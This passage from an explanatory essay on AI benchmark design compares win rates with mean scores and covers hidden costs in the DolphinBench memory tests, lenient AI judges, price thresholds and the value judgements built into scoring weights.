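| Mean win rate | 22 tasks | 44.5 subjects |
| Mean score | 13 tasks | 16 subjects |

Win rates are harder to rig than mean scores because cheating on a task can gain a model no more than first place on it. With a mean score, an enormous gain on a few tasks can make up for mediocre results on the rest. HELM's switch from win rates to mean scores made its ranking independent of the other models but probably easier to rig. The medians describe a typical model, and a model already close to first place would usually need inflated scores on fewer tasks.

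Developers can make a system look cheaper by moving costs to where the benchmark doesn't count them. In the DolphinBench tests that Rathi and colleagues ran with GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent cost about the same with the memory systems Supermemory ($64) and Mem0 ($62). But Supermemory's own processing cost another $282, compared with $35 for Mem0. Counting only the agent's cost would have missed most of the difference, so DolphinBench requires the total, including the cost of processing the earlier conversations. Rathi and colleagues argue that cost and latency are harder to game unnoticed than accuracy, which can depend on a lenient judge. They cite an audit of another memory benchmark in which an AI judge accepted about 63% of deliberately wrong answers that were on the right topic.

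Because prices change, an evaluator can publish both the current price and the price at which a decision would change. With *K* at $50, A remains the better choice for the retailer until it costs $5 more per attempt than B. If B stays at $1, the retailer can keep A until A's price passes $6, without repeating the test every time a provider changes its prices.

Weights always involve a value judgement, even though the composite score they produce can look neutral. Ranking by success rate alone involves one too, because it gives every other dimension a weight of zero. Publishing the weights lets readers see the judgement, and trying several sets of weights shows whether it affects the result. Suppose the retailer's customer-service team thinks a failed request costs $40 and its finance team thinks it costs $60. Both should choose A, so they don't need to agree on a figure. If the finance team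 instead thinks a failure costs $20, it should choose B. The retailer could help settle that disagreement by checking how much staff time past failures took up and how many customers left because of them, but more benchmark runs wouldn't settle it.
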